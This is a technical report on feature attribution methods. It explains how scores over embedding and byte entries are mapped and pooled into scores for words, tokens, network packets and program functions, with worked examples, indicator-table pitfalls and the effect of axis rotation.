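# Reporting feature attributions over tokens, words and packets instead of vector entries

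## From raw input to vector, and what an attribution method scores

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. Given a trained model and one input, a method assigns each part of the input an attribution score, which measures how much that part contributed to one output of the model. These methods had early success with image classifiers, where software can lay the scores over a photograph as a heat map and viewers can see whether the model relied on, for example, a dog or the lawn behind it. Researchers now apply the same methods to text, program code and network traffic, where it is much less clear what the parts of the input are.

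A text classifier receives text as a grid of numbers, with one row for each word or piece of a word, and the usual attribution methods score every number in the grid. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which describes a defence against hidden triggers in language models, uses the standard notation, in which a text of n pieces with d numbers each is an n-by-d grid and the gradient of the output is another grid of the same shape. *FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes VulDeePecker, a detector of vulnerable source code that receives 50 pieces of code with 200 numbers each, so a full explanation of one verdict consists of 10,000 scores. A programmer can't learn anything about the code from one of these scores, such as 0.02 for the number in row 37, column 114.

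In this report, a vector entry is one number in the array that the model receives. A unit is a part of the input that a person can recognise and that gets one score, such as a word, a network packet or a program function. Attribution methods mostly score vector entries, but people need scores for units.

### The stages of an input

He et al. wrote for security analysts, but the stages they describe for getting from an object to a verdict also fit other fields. The process starts with a raw object, such as a file, a sentence or a recording of network traffic. A program extracts features from it, such as the sequence of instructions in an Android app, and encodes them as an m by n array of numbers. The neural network is used only in the last stage, where it maps the array to an output such as "malware" or a probability.

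The attribution method works on the array alone. It returns another array of the same shape, in which each number is the score of the entry at the same position, and whoever wants to know what an entry stood for has to walk back through the encoding. That takes a record of which entries belong to which unit, the indicator. The arrays differ a good deal even among classifiers with similar jobs:

| Classifier | Raw object | Extracted features | Array | Scores per input |
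|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicus+ | PDF file | statistics of the file's structure | 135 × 1 | 135 |
| Drebin+ | Android app | statistics of the app's manifest and code | at least 545,000 × 1 | at least 545,000 |
| VulDeePecker | source code | sequence of code tokens | 50 × 200 | 10,000 |
| DAMD | Android app | sequence of N instructions | N × 8 | 8N |
| DR-VGG | Windows program | statistics of blocks of instructions | 20,000 × 18 | 360,000 |

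Mimicus+ has the vector entries that are easiest to interpret. Experts chose its 135 statistics by hand, so each entry has a name, and its score can mean something to a reader who knows the list. In VulDeePecker and DAMD, a whole row represents one code token or instruction, and the columns have no names. Even a readable row can be the wrong unit. He et al. point out that malice does not reside in single instructions. A malware analyst wants to know quickly which functions of the program are malicious, since analyzing one sample by hand takes about 92 minutes, according to the figure they cite. Attribution scores also cannot recover information that was discarded during extraction.

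### Tokens, embeddings, packets and flows

For text, the extraction step is tokenization, which splits a string into tokens. A token can be a word, a single character or a subword (a fragment of a word). *A Novel Mathematical Framework for Objective Characterization of Ideas* (2024) gives the example of "Natural Language Processing", which one tokenizer may split into three words and another into "Nat", "ural", "Lang", "uage" and "Processing". Fragments help a model handle misspelt words, but they also mean that a token is often something no reader would pick out as part of the sentence.

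The encoding step replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned during training. An embedding matrix at the model's input holds these lists. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes this matrix as mapping discrete tokens to vectors. Common embedding lengths range from 50 to 4,096 numbers or more. At 4,096 numbers per token, the five fragments above become 20,480 vector entries.

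Computers send network traffic in packets, small blocks that each carry a header (sender, receiver, protocol) and usually some content. A flow is the series of packets in one exchange between two machines, and many intrusion detectors receive a single row of statistics for each flow. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) use rows of this kind in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. The entries have names, so an analyst can read a score for "duration" directly, but they also constrain one another. A maximum cannot be below the mean, a stored range must equal the maximum minus the minimum, and the protocol takes up several entries, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. An attribution method that changes entries one at a time can give the model rows that break these rules, and the scores then depend partly on how the model responds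 to inputs it will never receive in actual use.

### Why a pixel is readable and an embedding entry is not

A pixel is already close to being a unit. It has a colour and a place in the picture, and it forms a shape with its neighbours that a viewer recognises. A colour pixel is actually several vector entries, one for each colour channel, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, combined the channel scores before drawing their heat maps. Hardly anyone notices that step because it is obvious which entries belong together and what they show.

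An entry of a word embedding has no such place. In the earliest word vectors, each entry recorded how often a word occurred near one particular context word, so one could name the entry. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) recounts how Word2Vec and GloVe then condensed this information into far fewer entries, which could no longer be named. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, considers it unlikely that any one entry describes positive sentiment, even if all positive words have similar embeddings.

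For transformers, the architecture behind current large language models, there is also a mathematical reason. A transformer carries a vector for each token from layer to layer. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as the token's embedding, and every layer reads from it and writes to it through matrices. We can therefore rotate all the vectors and build the opposite rotation into the matrices. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that this leaves the function identical but changes the coordinates completely. For models with RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, *ARO* (2026) gives the condition that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share one rotation.

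Training disturbs this symmetry. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had extreme values that arbitrary axes would not produce. They suspect the cause is Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also holds that there are no preferred axes before training and some special ones after it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) goes further and reads meaning from the plus or minus sign of individual entries, though it still treats a concept as a pattern of signs across a subset of entries.

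McCann (2026), by contrast, found in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that the internal coordinates of nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, differed by what was statistically indistinguishable from a random rotation. Entry 114 in one copy, for example, has no counterpart in another. McCann leaves open whether this holds for models above ten billion parameters. Some coordinates are unusual, and a few may carry information, but none of these findings shows how a reader could use the score of a single coordinate.

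### Gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients

F(x) denotes the output under study, for example the probability of the label "positive", and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) denotes the vector entries. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list of n numbers in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to a baseline x′. The baseline is a reference input that represents absence. It is needed because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. For images, the baseline is often an all-black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used embeddings of all zeros, while Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, used the embedding of the padding token, a filler without content.

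The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one nudges an entry:

∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

This measures sensitivity and ignores how large the entry is. Gradient times input corrects for that:

xᵢ · ∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, brings in the baseline:

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

An entry's score is its average gradient along the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1), multiplied by the entry's change between the two. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 percent of the integral, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

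Integrated gradients has a property that the other two formulas lack in general. Completeness means that the scores add up to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline:

a₁ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

With completeness, scores are shares of a definite amount. A negative share belongs to an entry that pulled the output down.

For example, let F(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 be a model with two input entries. Its output is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 on the input (2, 1) and 1 on the baseline (0, 0), so there is a difference of 4 to explain.

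| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 2 · 3 = 6 | 1 · (−2) = −2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (2 − 0) · 3 = 6 | (1 − 0) · (−2) = −2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | (2 − 1) · 3 = 3 | (1 − 1) · (−2) = 0 | 3 |

The gradients are the model's weights, and their sum is unrelated to the 4. With a zero baseline, gradient times input and integrated gradients give the same scores, because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere and averaging it changes nothing. If the baseline moves to (1, 1), where the output is 2, the integrated gradients scores sum to only 3, and x₂ scores zero because it equals its baseline value. Both sets of scores are correct for their respective baselines. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method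 is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the baseline along with the scores.

If x₁ and x₂ in the same model together form the embedding of one word, a rotation of the axes can change the embedding from (2, 1) to (2, −1) and the weights from (3, −2) to (0.2, −3.6). The output is still 0.4 + 3.6 + 1 = 5, and the output for every other word is also unchanged, provided that all the embeddings are rotated in the same way. Gradient times input now gives 0.4 and 3.6 instead of 6 and −2, so the second entry, which used to lower the output, now accounts for nine tenths of the rise. The two scores still sum to 4, so the word's total contribution is unchanged and only the split between its entries differs.

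Gradient times input can miss a contribution altogether when a model is not linear. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of x = 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the full 1.

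Something similar happens in trained language models. McCann used the gradient at a single point to predict how replacing a layer's contribution with its average would change the loss of a Pythia-70m model. Across six layers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the measured changes. Integrated gradients reached 0.98, but a high correlation is expected because completeness makes the prediction equal to the measurement, apart from the error in approximating the integral with a sum. The plain gradient's low correlation is more informative, though it rests on six data points.

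Many paths from baseline to input satisfy completeness, so completeness alone does not determine which method to use. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line was special, but other researchers found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave four sets of conditions, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a stated class of methods.

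### Getting to one score per unit

Readers can interpret a score for a word, but not always reliably. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each, with random importance scores shown as colours behind the words, and asked how important one of the words had been to the model. Word length influenced the answers, even though the colour showed the importance directly. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed this effect. So presentation also matters, once each unit has a score to present.

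Researchers get those scores in three main ways. One is pooling, which means computing a score for each vector entry and combining the scores of each unit's entries into one number. Researchers usually pool because it takes little compute. *ABLE* (2026), which maps language models by their attributions, sums gradient times input over each token's embedding and needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample. Researchers are still developing gradient-based token scores. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested new ones on six large language models and did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

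Masking replaces the content of a whole unit to imitate its absence and records the change in output. LIME and Shapley values build on this idea. Masking needs no gradients, so it also works on a closed model that outsiders can only query, the setting of *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025). However, it requires more runs of the model. The simplest version, described in the course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7*, needs one extra run for every token.

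The remaining way is to rewrite the model as a function of the units themselves, for example with one switch per word that turns the word on or off, and apply the attribution method to that function. The method then returns one score per unit without a pooling rule, and a property such as completeness applies directly to the units.

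## The indicator that links vector entries to units

Pooling and masking both rely on the indicator. For the word "unbelievable", it identifies which scores to combine when pooling and which numbers to overwrite to remove the word when masking. Mistakes in the indicator are easy to overlook, because a wrong one still produces a plausible list of words or packets with scores.

### Four forms of one object

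He and colleagues define the indicator formally in FINER, their framework for explaining security classifiers. They use four spaces. The first three correspond to the raw object, features and array described earlier, and the domain space adds the units:

| Space | Contents | Android app | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem space | the raw object | the app's file | a string of characters |
| Feature space | the extracted features | a sequence of instructions | a sequence of tokens |
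| Vector space | an m by n array of numbers | 8 numbers per instruction | one embedding per token |
| Domain space | the units | the app's functions | the words |

If x is the raw object, α the extraction step and φ the encoding step, the model receives the array v = φ(α(x)).

A separate function h splits the raw object into units, which He and colleagues call intelligible components. The user supplies h, usually with an existing tool. Androguard finds function boundaries in Android apps, Binary Ninja does so in Windows programs, and a lexical analyser finds the tokens in source code. Experts can also have h merge parts they know to be unimportant. If the user doesn't supply h, FINER treats the extracted features as units.

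The model therefore works on φ(α(x)), while the analyst thinks in terms of h(x), and neither contains a reference to the other. The indicator connects them with a table I and a list L. The table has the same shape as v and holds a unit number at every position. The list gives the unit that each number stands for. If I has a 2 in row 5, column 3, and L[2] is an exclamation mark, then the entry of v in row 5, column 3 belongs to that exclamation mark. The model's input determines the table's shape, but the list can be short or very long. He and colleagues report averages on the order of 10,000 units per input for DAMD, 1,000 for DR-VGG and 10 for VulDeePecker.

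Gradient methods use the table after scoring, to collect the scores of all entries with the same number. LIME and Shapley methods choose units from the list to remove, then use the table just before each run of the model to find the matching vector entries.

### A word in three pieces

Take the text "unbelievable!" and a tokenizer of the kind used with BERT, an early transformer. It splits the word into "un", "##believ" and "##able", where the two hash signs mean that a piece continues the previous one. It also adds a start marker (CLS) and an end marker (SEP), and here it fills the last free place with a padding token (PAD). With embeddings of only four numbers, to keep the example small, the array is 7 by 4 and the indicator looks like this:

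| Token | Unit | Row of the table I |
|---|---|---|
| start marker | none | 0 0 0 0 |
| un | unbelievable | 1 1 1 1 |
| ##believ | unbelievable | 1 1 1 1 |
| ##able | unbelievable | 1 1 1 1 |
| ! | ! | 2 2 2 2 |
| end marker | none | 0 0 0 0 |
| padding | none | 0 0 0 0 |

The list has two items, "unbelievable" under 1 and "!" under 2. Twelve entries belong to the word and four to the exclamation mark. The remaining twelve are marked 0, meaning they belong to no unit.

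Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch models, has a similar table called a feature mask. Its documentation shows a 4 by 4 input divided into four squares, with the numbers 0 to 3 each filling one square. The mask may be smaller than the input if the software can repeat its values to match the input's shape, so a single column of seven numbers is enough for the sentence above.

Copying the indicator into Captum can lead to two errors. Captum has no reserved number for "no unit", so it would treat the start marker, the end marker and the padding as one more unit and remove them together. Also, when Captum removes a unit, it writes the unit's whole score into each of its entries. The score of "unbelievable" is therefore the value in any one of its twelve entries, and summing them gives twelve times the right value.

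### Three packets

The second example is a classifier that reads the first 50 bytes of each packet, with one vector entry per byte. It receives three packets of 60, 40 and 80 bytes. A program cuts the two longer packets to 50 bytes, pads the short one with zeros and joins the results into a vector of 150 entries.

| Packet | Original length | Entries with content | Padding | Bytes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
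| 1 | 60 | 1–50 | none | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 51–90 | 91–100 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 101–150 | none | 30 |

The indicator is fifty 1s, forty 2s, ten 0s and fifty 3s. Of the original 180 bytes, 140 reach the model.

A reliable way to build this table is to put the unit numbers through the same steps as the data, so that each label moves with its byte. The program starts with sixty 1s, forty 2s and eighty 3s, cuts each run to 50 or pads it to 50 with 0s, and joins the runs. For text, many tokenizers can return the first and last character position of each token, which serves the same purpose.

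### FINER's algorithm

He and colleagues build the indicator differently. Their algorithm encodes each unit on its own and looks for the result in the array of the whole input:

1. Encode the whole input as v = φ(α(x)).
2. Create the table I in the shape of v and fill it with 0s.
3. Create an empty list L and set the counter i to 0.
4. Take the next unit d from h(x).
5. Encode this unit alone, as φ(α(d)).
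6. Find the entries of v that occur in the encoded unit.
7. If there are none, discard the unit and return to step 4.
8. Otherwise write i into I at those entries, store d as L[i], increase i by 1 and return to step 4.
9. After the last unit, return I and L.

This procedure is attractive because it only has to call α and φ, regardless of how they work internally. For "unbelievable!", step 5 encodes the word as its three pieces and step 6 finds them in rows 2 to 4. The exclamation mark follows in row 5.

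But the table starts out full of 0s, and the first unit is also numbered 0. If the algorithm is followed literally, it returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 for the seven rows, which doesn't distinguish "unbelievable" from the markers and the padding. Suppose the rows' scores are 0.30 for the start marker, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05 for the three pieces, 0.10 for the exclamation mark, 0.15 for the end marker and 0 for the padding. If the program adds the scores for each unit, "unbelievable" should get 0.30, but with this table it gets 0.75. Numbering the units from 1 fixes this, as does filling the empty table with a number that no unit can have, such as −1.

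Padding also causes a problem in step 5. VulDeePecker's arrays always have 50 rows, so φ turns a single code token into one row of content and 49 rows of padding. Every unit then matches the padding in v, and the padding ends up assigned to the last unit. An implementation has to strip the padding from the encoded unit before searching for the unit in v.

Step 6 is the easiest to get wrong because it compares values. In the text "good food, good service", both occurrences of "good" have the same embedding. If we count the comma as a unit and leave out the markers, the algorithm first gives both occurrences the number 0. When it reaches the second "good", it matches both again and overwrites their numbers with 3, so the table ends up as 3, 1, 2, 3, 4. The first "good" is still listed but has no entries assigned to it, so it scores zero, and the second gets the contributions of both.

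Almost all functions in program code share some instructions, so a search that compares single instructions would constantly assign every copy of a common instruction to the last function that contains it. Under FINER's definition, an entry can count as part of a unit only if its value exists there. This allows an implementation to check the entry's position too, which is essential when content repeats.

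Users sometimes want to merge repetitions. If a person's name occurs five times in a prompt, removing one occurrence changes little while the other four remain. Captum lets users give several segments of a text the same number, then removes those segments together and reports one score. The merged score is correct as long as its label makes clear that it covers all five occurrences.

### What has to hold for the table to work

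A table with one number per position can assign each entry to only one unit. This works for words, packets and functions, which do not overlap, but not for a set of units that includes both a phrase and a word within it. Captum's input class for images allows overlap by giving each unit a separate yes-or-no mask, so a pixel can belong to several units. Masking works as before, since the program removes one unit at a time. When Captum draws the scores as a heat map, it adds up the scores of all the units that cover a pixel. Overlap is a problem for pooling, because shared entries count twice and the unit scores no longer add up to the total.

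FINER also requires that feature extraction work on each unit separately. For example, a word must get the same rows when φ(α(d)) encodes it alone as when it encodes the whole sentence. According to He and colleagues, this holds for classifiers that take their features from individual tokens, instructions or instruction blocks. It can also hold piece by piece, as when a program processes each section of a Windows file independently. An average over all the packets of a flow breaks the condition because it depends on all of them together.

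The indicator can also fail less obviously on ordinary text, because many tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word. "Service" after a space is then a different token from "service" at the start of a string. If the word is encoded alone, its token doesn't match the one in the sentence, so step 7 discards the word even though the model received it. Character positions avoid this problem because they come from the sentence as the model received it.

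### Numbers in the wrong place

If a programmer numbers the tokens of "unbelievable!" by word as 1, 1, 1, 2 but forgets that the tokenizer has put a start marker in front, each number is assigned one token too early. The word then consists of the start marker, "un" and "##believ", the exclamation mark gets the score of "##able", and the exclamation mark's own token is assigned to no unit.

With packets, the typical mistake is to calculate positions from the original lengths. Packet 1 then runs from entry 1 to 60 and packet 2 from 61 to 100. This assigns the first ten bytes of packet 2 to packet 1, and if the packets begin with a standard IPv4 header, those bytes include packet 2's length and protocol. Packet 2 is assigned ten bytes of padding instead. Packet 3 happens to start at the right entry, 101, because 60 and 40 make 100, so checking only the last packet won't reveal the mistake.

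Another risk is that units from different input arrays get merged. Captum's Shapley methods treat entries with the same indicator number as one unit, even across arrays. If one array holds packet bytes and the other holds text from a log, and the numbering of both starts at 0, the first packet and the first word become a single unit. To keep them separate, the second array's numbering has to continue where the first's ended.

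Checking completeness does not reveal any of these pooling errors, because the scores of all units and of the entries without a unit add up to the same total however the entries are divided. A better test is to change one unit in the raw input without changing its length, encode the input again and compare the two arrays. Only entries with that unit's number should differ.

### Padding and truncated content

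Whether padding receives a nonzero score depends on the model and the method. Transformers usually take a second array that masks padding in their attention layers, and if the output does not depend on the padding, the padding's score is zero. A simple network that reads 150 bytes may have no such mask, so its gradient at a padding byte can be large. Integrated gradients still gives that byte a score of zero if the byte and its baseline are both zero.

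A score on padding can be correct. The ten zeros after packet 2 show that the packet was only 40 bytes long, and a classifier may well use that length. The score should appear on its own line, because adding it to packet 2 would suggest that the packet's content mattered, and adding it to packet 3 would attribute it to the wrong packet.

Truncation leaves some units with no entries in the vector. If a piece of code has 60 tokens and VulDeePecker's array has 50 rows, the last ten tokens are left out. FINER drops such units from the list, which is better than showing them with a score of zero. A zero suggests that the model received the token and did not use it, when the model never received it and might have classified the code differently with a longer input. An analyst looking for a vulnerability needs to know that the model did not examine those ten tokens.

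A partly truncated unit stays in the list, but its score covers only what remained. Packet 3 has lost 30 of its 80 bytes and may rank below packet 2 for that reason alone. Matching by value can also give a score to content that is entirely missing. If the word "good" occurs once near the start of a text and again beyond the cut-off, the algorithm matches the late occurrence to the early one and gives the missing word the early one's score.

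### Special tokens and punctuation

The markers at the start and end of a text are harder to classify than padding, because the model does process them and they can affect its output. In the example above, the start and end markers together scored 0.45 out of a total of 0.85. A display that shows only "unbelievable" at 0.30 and "!" at 0.10 leaves out more than half of that total.

Current libraries differ in their defaults. Captum's *Interpretable Input* documentation describes an option to skip tokens that do not interest the user, such as special tokens. Captum keeps the skipped tokens in place during masking and gives them no score. The option is off by default, so the start marker counts as one of six units in the documentation's example, "This is a test."

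Interpreto, a newer library for language models, ignores special tokens by default, and its *attribution walkthrough* shows how to include them. In *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) say the library scores words by default because special tokens and word fragments can be difficult to interpret. According to Interpreto's *API* documentation, its gradient methods group the scores after computing them, while its other methods group the tokens in the mask. Poché and colleagues list Captum and three other libraries as lacking a setting for tokens, words or sentences. Captum's users can still get word scores, but they have to write the table themselves.

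The question matters more for chat models, because software wraps every message in a template. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) measured how much each prompt token contributed to a model's answer and to its later explanation of that answer, then compared the two sets of scores. For the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, they held a list of tokens fixed during masking and left them out of the comparison. The list includes the markers for the beginning of the text, the start and end of the header that names the speaker, and the end of a turn, as well as a newline symbol.

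A list of this kind matches tokens regardless of their position. In Llama's template, the speaker's role appears between the two header markers as an ordinary word, so the list misses it. The list does include the newline symbol, so it also matches newlines that the user typed, perhaps to separate two answer options. A record of which positions came from the user's text would handle both cases correctly.

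There is less agreement about punctuation. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, average the scores of each word's tokens and exclude punctuation so that the result reflects the meaning of the text. Admoni and colleagues say in their main text that they excluded punctuation, but in the appendix that lists the excluded tokens they say the main experiments kept it because it may reflect behaviour the model has learned. The list contains no comma or full stop, which supports the appendix. Keeping punctuation is also better if the aim is to find out what the model relied on, since an exclamation mark after "unbelievable" can help turn a neutral remark into praise or outrage. A reader who finds the mark distracting can hide it after seeing its score.

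Holding a marker fixed affects the total differently from deleting its score afterwards. If the markers stay in place in every run, including the one with all units masked, they contribute nothing to the difference between the runs, and the units' Shapley values still add up to that difference. The same is true of integrated gradients if the baseline contains the same markers in the same positions. If the baseline also replaces the markers and a program then deletes their scores, the remaining scores fall short of the total, by 0.45 in the example. Printing this shortfall next to the unit scores takes one line and lets the reader judge how much of the output the words account for.

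## Scoring vector entries and pooling them into units

Once the indicator is correct, the way to score units with the least computation is to score every vector entry and combine the results. One forward pass gives the output and one backward pass gives its gradient with respect to all the entries, so the number of units hardly affects the amount of computation. According to Sarpong and Commey, integrated gradients needs one such pair of passes for every point on its path. Exact Shapley values need 2ⁿ forward passes for n features, which is more than a million for 20 words. In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025) measured 0.80 seconds per text for gradient times input at both 40 and 512 tokens, while integrated gradients took 0.82 seconds at 40 tokens and 1.79 seconds at 512.

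Pooling also needs no second model whose errors could distort the explanation, because the gradients come from the classifier itself. LIME instead fits a regression to the classifier's outputs on altered inputs, and He and colleagues note that the time for this fit can grow with the cube of the number of vector entries. *ABLE* also justifies using gradient times input on the grounds that its simple formula makes it possible to analyse how stable the scores are.

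To score vector entries, the user needs access to the model's internals. The user also has to choose a rule for combining the entries' scores, and that choice can reverse the result.

### Five pooling rules and one example

Let u₁, …, uₙ be the scores of a unit's n vector entries. The sum adds them, and the mean divides this sum by n. The L1 norm adds their absolute values. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The dot product starts from a token's embedding e and the gradient g at that embedding:

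e · g = e₁g₁ + … + eₙgₙ

Each term is the gradient times input score of one entry, so the dot product is simply the sum applied to gradient times input.

Suppose a sentiment classifier represents each word in the input "not good" as a vector with three entries. Integrated gradients assigns scores of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.3 to the entries for "not", and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the entries for "good".

| Rule | Calculation for "not" | "not" | "good" | Total |
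|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Mean | −0.2 / 3 | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| L1 norm | 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| L2 norm | √(0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09) | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

The sums attribute a 0.4 increase in the output to "good" and a 0.2 decrease to "not". Both norms score "not" about three times as high as "good", but they don't show the direction of its effect. The six entry scores add up to 0.2, the difference between the output on this text and on the baseline. Summing only regroups these scores, so the word scores also add up to 0.2. Taking the mean keeps the sign but divides the total by three. The mean ranks tokens exactly as the sum does because all tokens have the same number of entries, but the two can rank words differently when several subwords form a word.

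FINER (He et al.) uses the L1 norm whenever the entry scores come from a gradient method. With integrated gradients, a program function that strongly lowered the malware score can then appear near the top of the list of suspicious functions. An analyst who trusts the list would start with code that made the program look harmless.

Papers also use the same name for different calculations. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, define their L2 score without the square root. This doesn't change the ranking but exaggerates the differences, so "not" would score 0.5 and "good" 0.06, a factor of eight. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found that the choice between mean and L2 norm strongly affected how faithful some methods appeared. The choice made almost no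 difference for saliency. Saliency returns absolute gradients, so its "mean" is an L1 norm divided by n.

Both families of rules remain in use. *GBC* (2026) studies systems of several language-model agents and measures how much one agent's text influences another's. It uses either the L1 norm of the gradient or the dot product, then takes the average or the maximum over the tokens, which gives four variants.

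### A word as a one-hot vector

The dot product also follows from treating the word itself as the model's input. Looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying the embedding matrix by a one-hot vector z. This vector has one position for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word in the text and 0 everywhere else, so the multiplication picks out one embedding. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, carried the gradient back through this step. Increasing zⱼ slightly adds the same fraction of word j's embedding wⱼ to the model's input, so the chain rule gives

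∂F / ∂zⱼ = wⱼ · g

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient with respect to zⱼ by zⱼ. For the word at that position, zⱼ is 1 and wⱼ is its embedding e, so the score is e · g. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the other 49,999 have zⱼ = 0 and therefore score 0. The score e · g equals the sum of the gradient times input scores over the embedding's entries, so we get this sum without having to choose a pooling rule.

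Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, arrived at the same formula and considered it more principled than an earlier score, the mean of the absolute gradients. They ignored the zeros in the one-hot vector because a zero there only means that the input is some other word, whereas a black pixel can carry information. They also warned that a word that occurs twice needs two copies of its embedding, because with a single copy the software merges the gradients of both occurrences.

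The formula extends to larger units if the model computes a vector for each of them. Denil and colleagues used a network that builds a vector for every sentence of a film review, and ranked the sentences by the absolute value of the dot product between this vector and its gradient. A separate classifier, trained on full reviews, was right on 83.0 percent of full reviews, 82.8 percent of reviews cut to the top-ranked fifth of their sentences, and 73.2 percent of reviews cut to a random fifth. The ranking therefore found sentences that indicate the verdict, although the absolute value hides whether a sentence counted for or against it.

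Sums are also convenient for comparing two outputs, for example to explain why a language model preferred one next token to another. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for the two outputs, the dot product with their difference equals the difference between the separate dot products, because e · (g₁ − g₂) = e · g₁ − e · g₂. With norms, the two calculations can differ. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each has an L2 norm of 1, so the norms differ by 0, but the L2 norm of the difference between the gradients is 1.41. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) takes the gradient of the difference between the two outputs and then its L1 or L2 norm, rather than subtracting two separate norms.

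### What happens when the axes rotate

In the earlier example with two entries, a rotation changed the scores from 6 and −2 to 0.4 and 3.6 but left their total at 4. This holds in general. If a matrix R rotates every embedding and the model undoes the rotation in its next step, the gradient rotates together with the embedding. The new dot product is

(Re) · (Rg) = eᵀRᵀRg = e · g

because RᵀR is the identity matrix for any rotation. The same doesn't hold for a norm of the entrywise products. Take a word with embedding (1, 0) and gradient (0, 1), and rotate both by 45 degrees:

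| Quantity | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Gradient | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Entrywise products | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Sum of the products | 0 | 0 |
| L1 norm of the products | 0 | 1 |
| L2 norm of the products | 0 | 0.71 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 1 | 1 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of the gradient's entries | 1 | 0 |

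The two columns describe the same word in two models that give the same output for every text. By the L1 norm of the products, the word is irrelevant in one model and important in the other. The L2 norm of the raw gradient avoids this problem because it is the gradient's length, which a rotation doesn't change. It is easily confused with the L2 norm of the products, since papers may call both "the L2 norm".

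The last row shows that adding up raw gradients can also mislead. This sum is the dot product of the gradient with the vector (1, 1, …, 1), a direction that has no special meaning in an embedding. Sushil and colleagues saw the problem with a classifier for synthetic medical notes. They had labelled a note as septic only if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation without negating them. For a note that the classifier correctly labelled as not septic, the dot product of gradient and embedding gave positive scores to "negative" and "infection", as in "negative for infection", and negative scores to "altered mental status" and "hyperglycemia". These scores fit the rule. The sum of the raw gradients often had the opposite sign for the same word, which they attribute to embedding entries that can be negative.

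Stretching the axes changes even the length of the gradient. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the general case, in which any invertible matrix changes the coordinates and the next layer's weights absorb its inverse. When an axis is stretched, the embedding grows along it and the gradient shrinks by the same factor, so their dot product stays the same. But suppose two words have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), so that the first ranks higher by gradient length. If the first axis becomes ten times as long, the first gradient becomes (0.1, 0) and the second word ranks higher. Transformers that normalise the length of each vector do not allow such uneven stretching, but a simpler network that begins with a matrix multiplication does.

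### Sums along a path

Summing preserves completeness only if the entry scores are already complete. Gradient-times-input scores generally aren't, as the earlier ReLU example showed, and pooling can't fix that.

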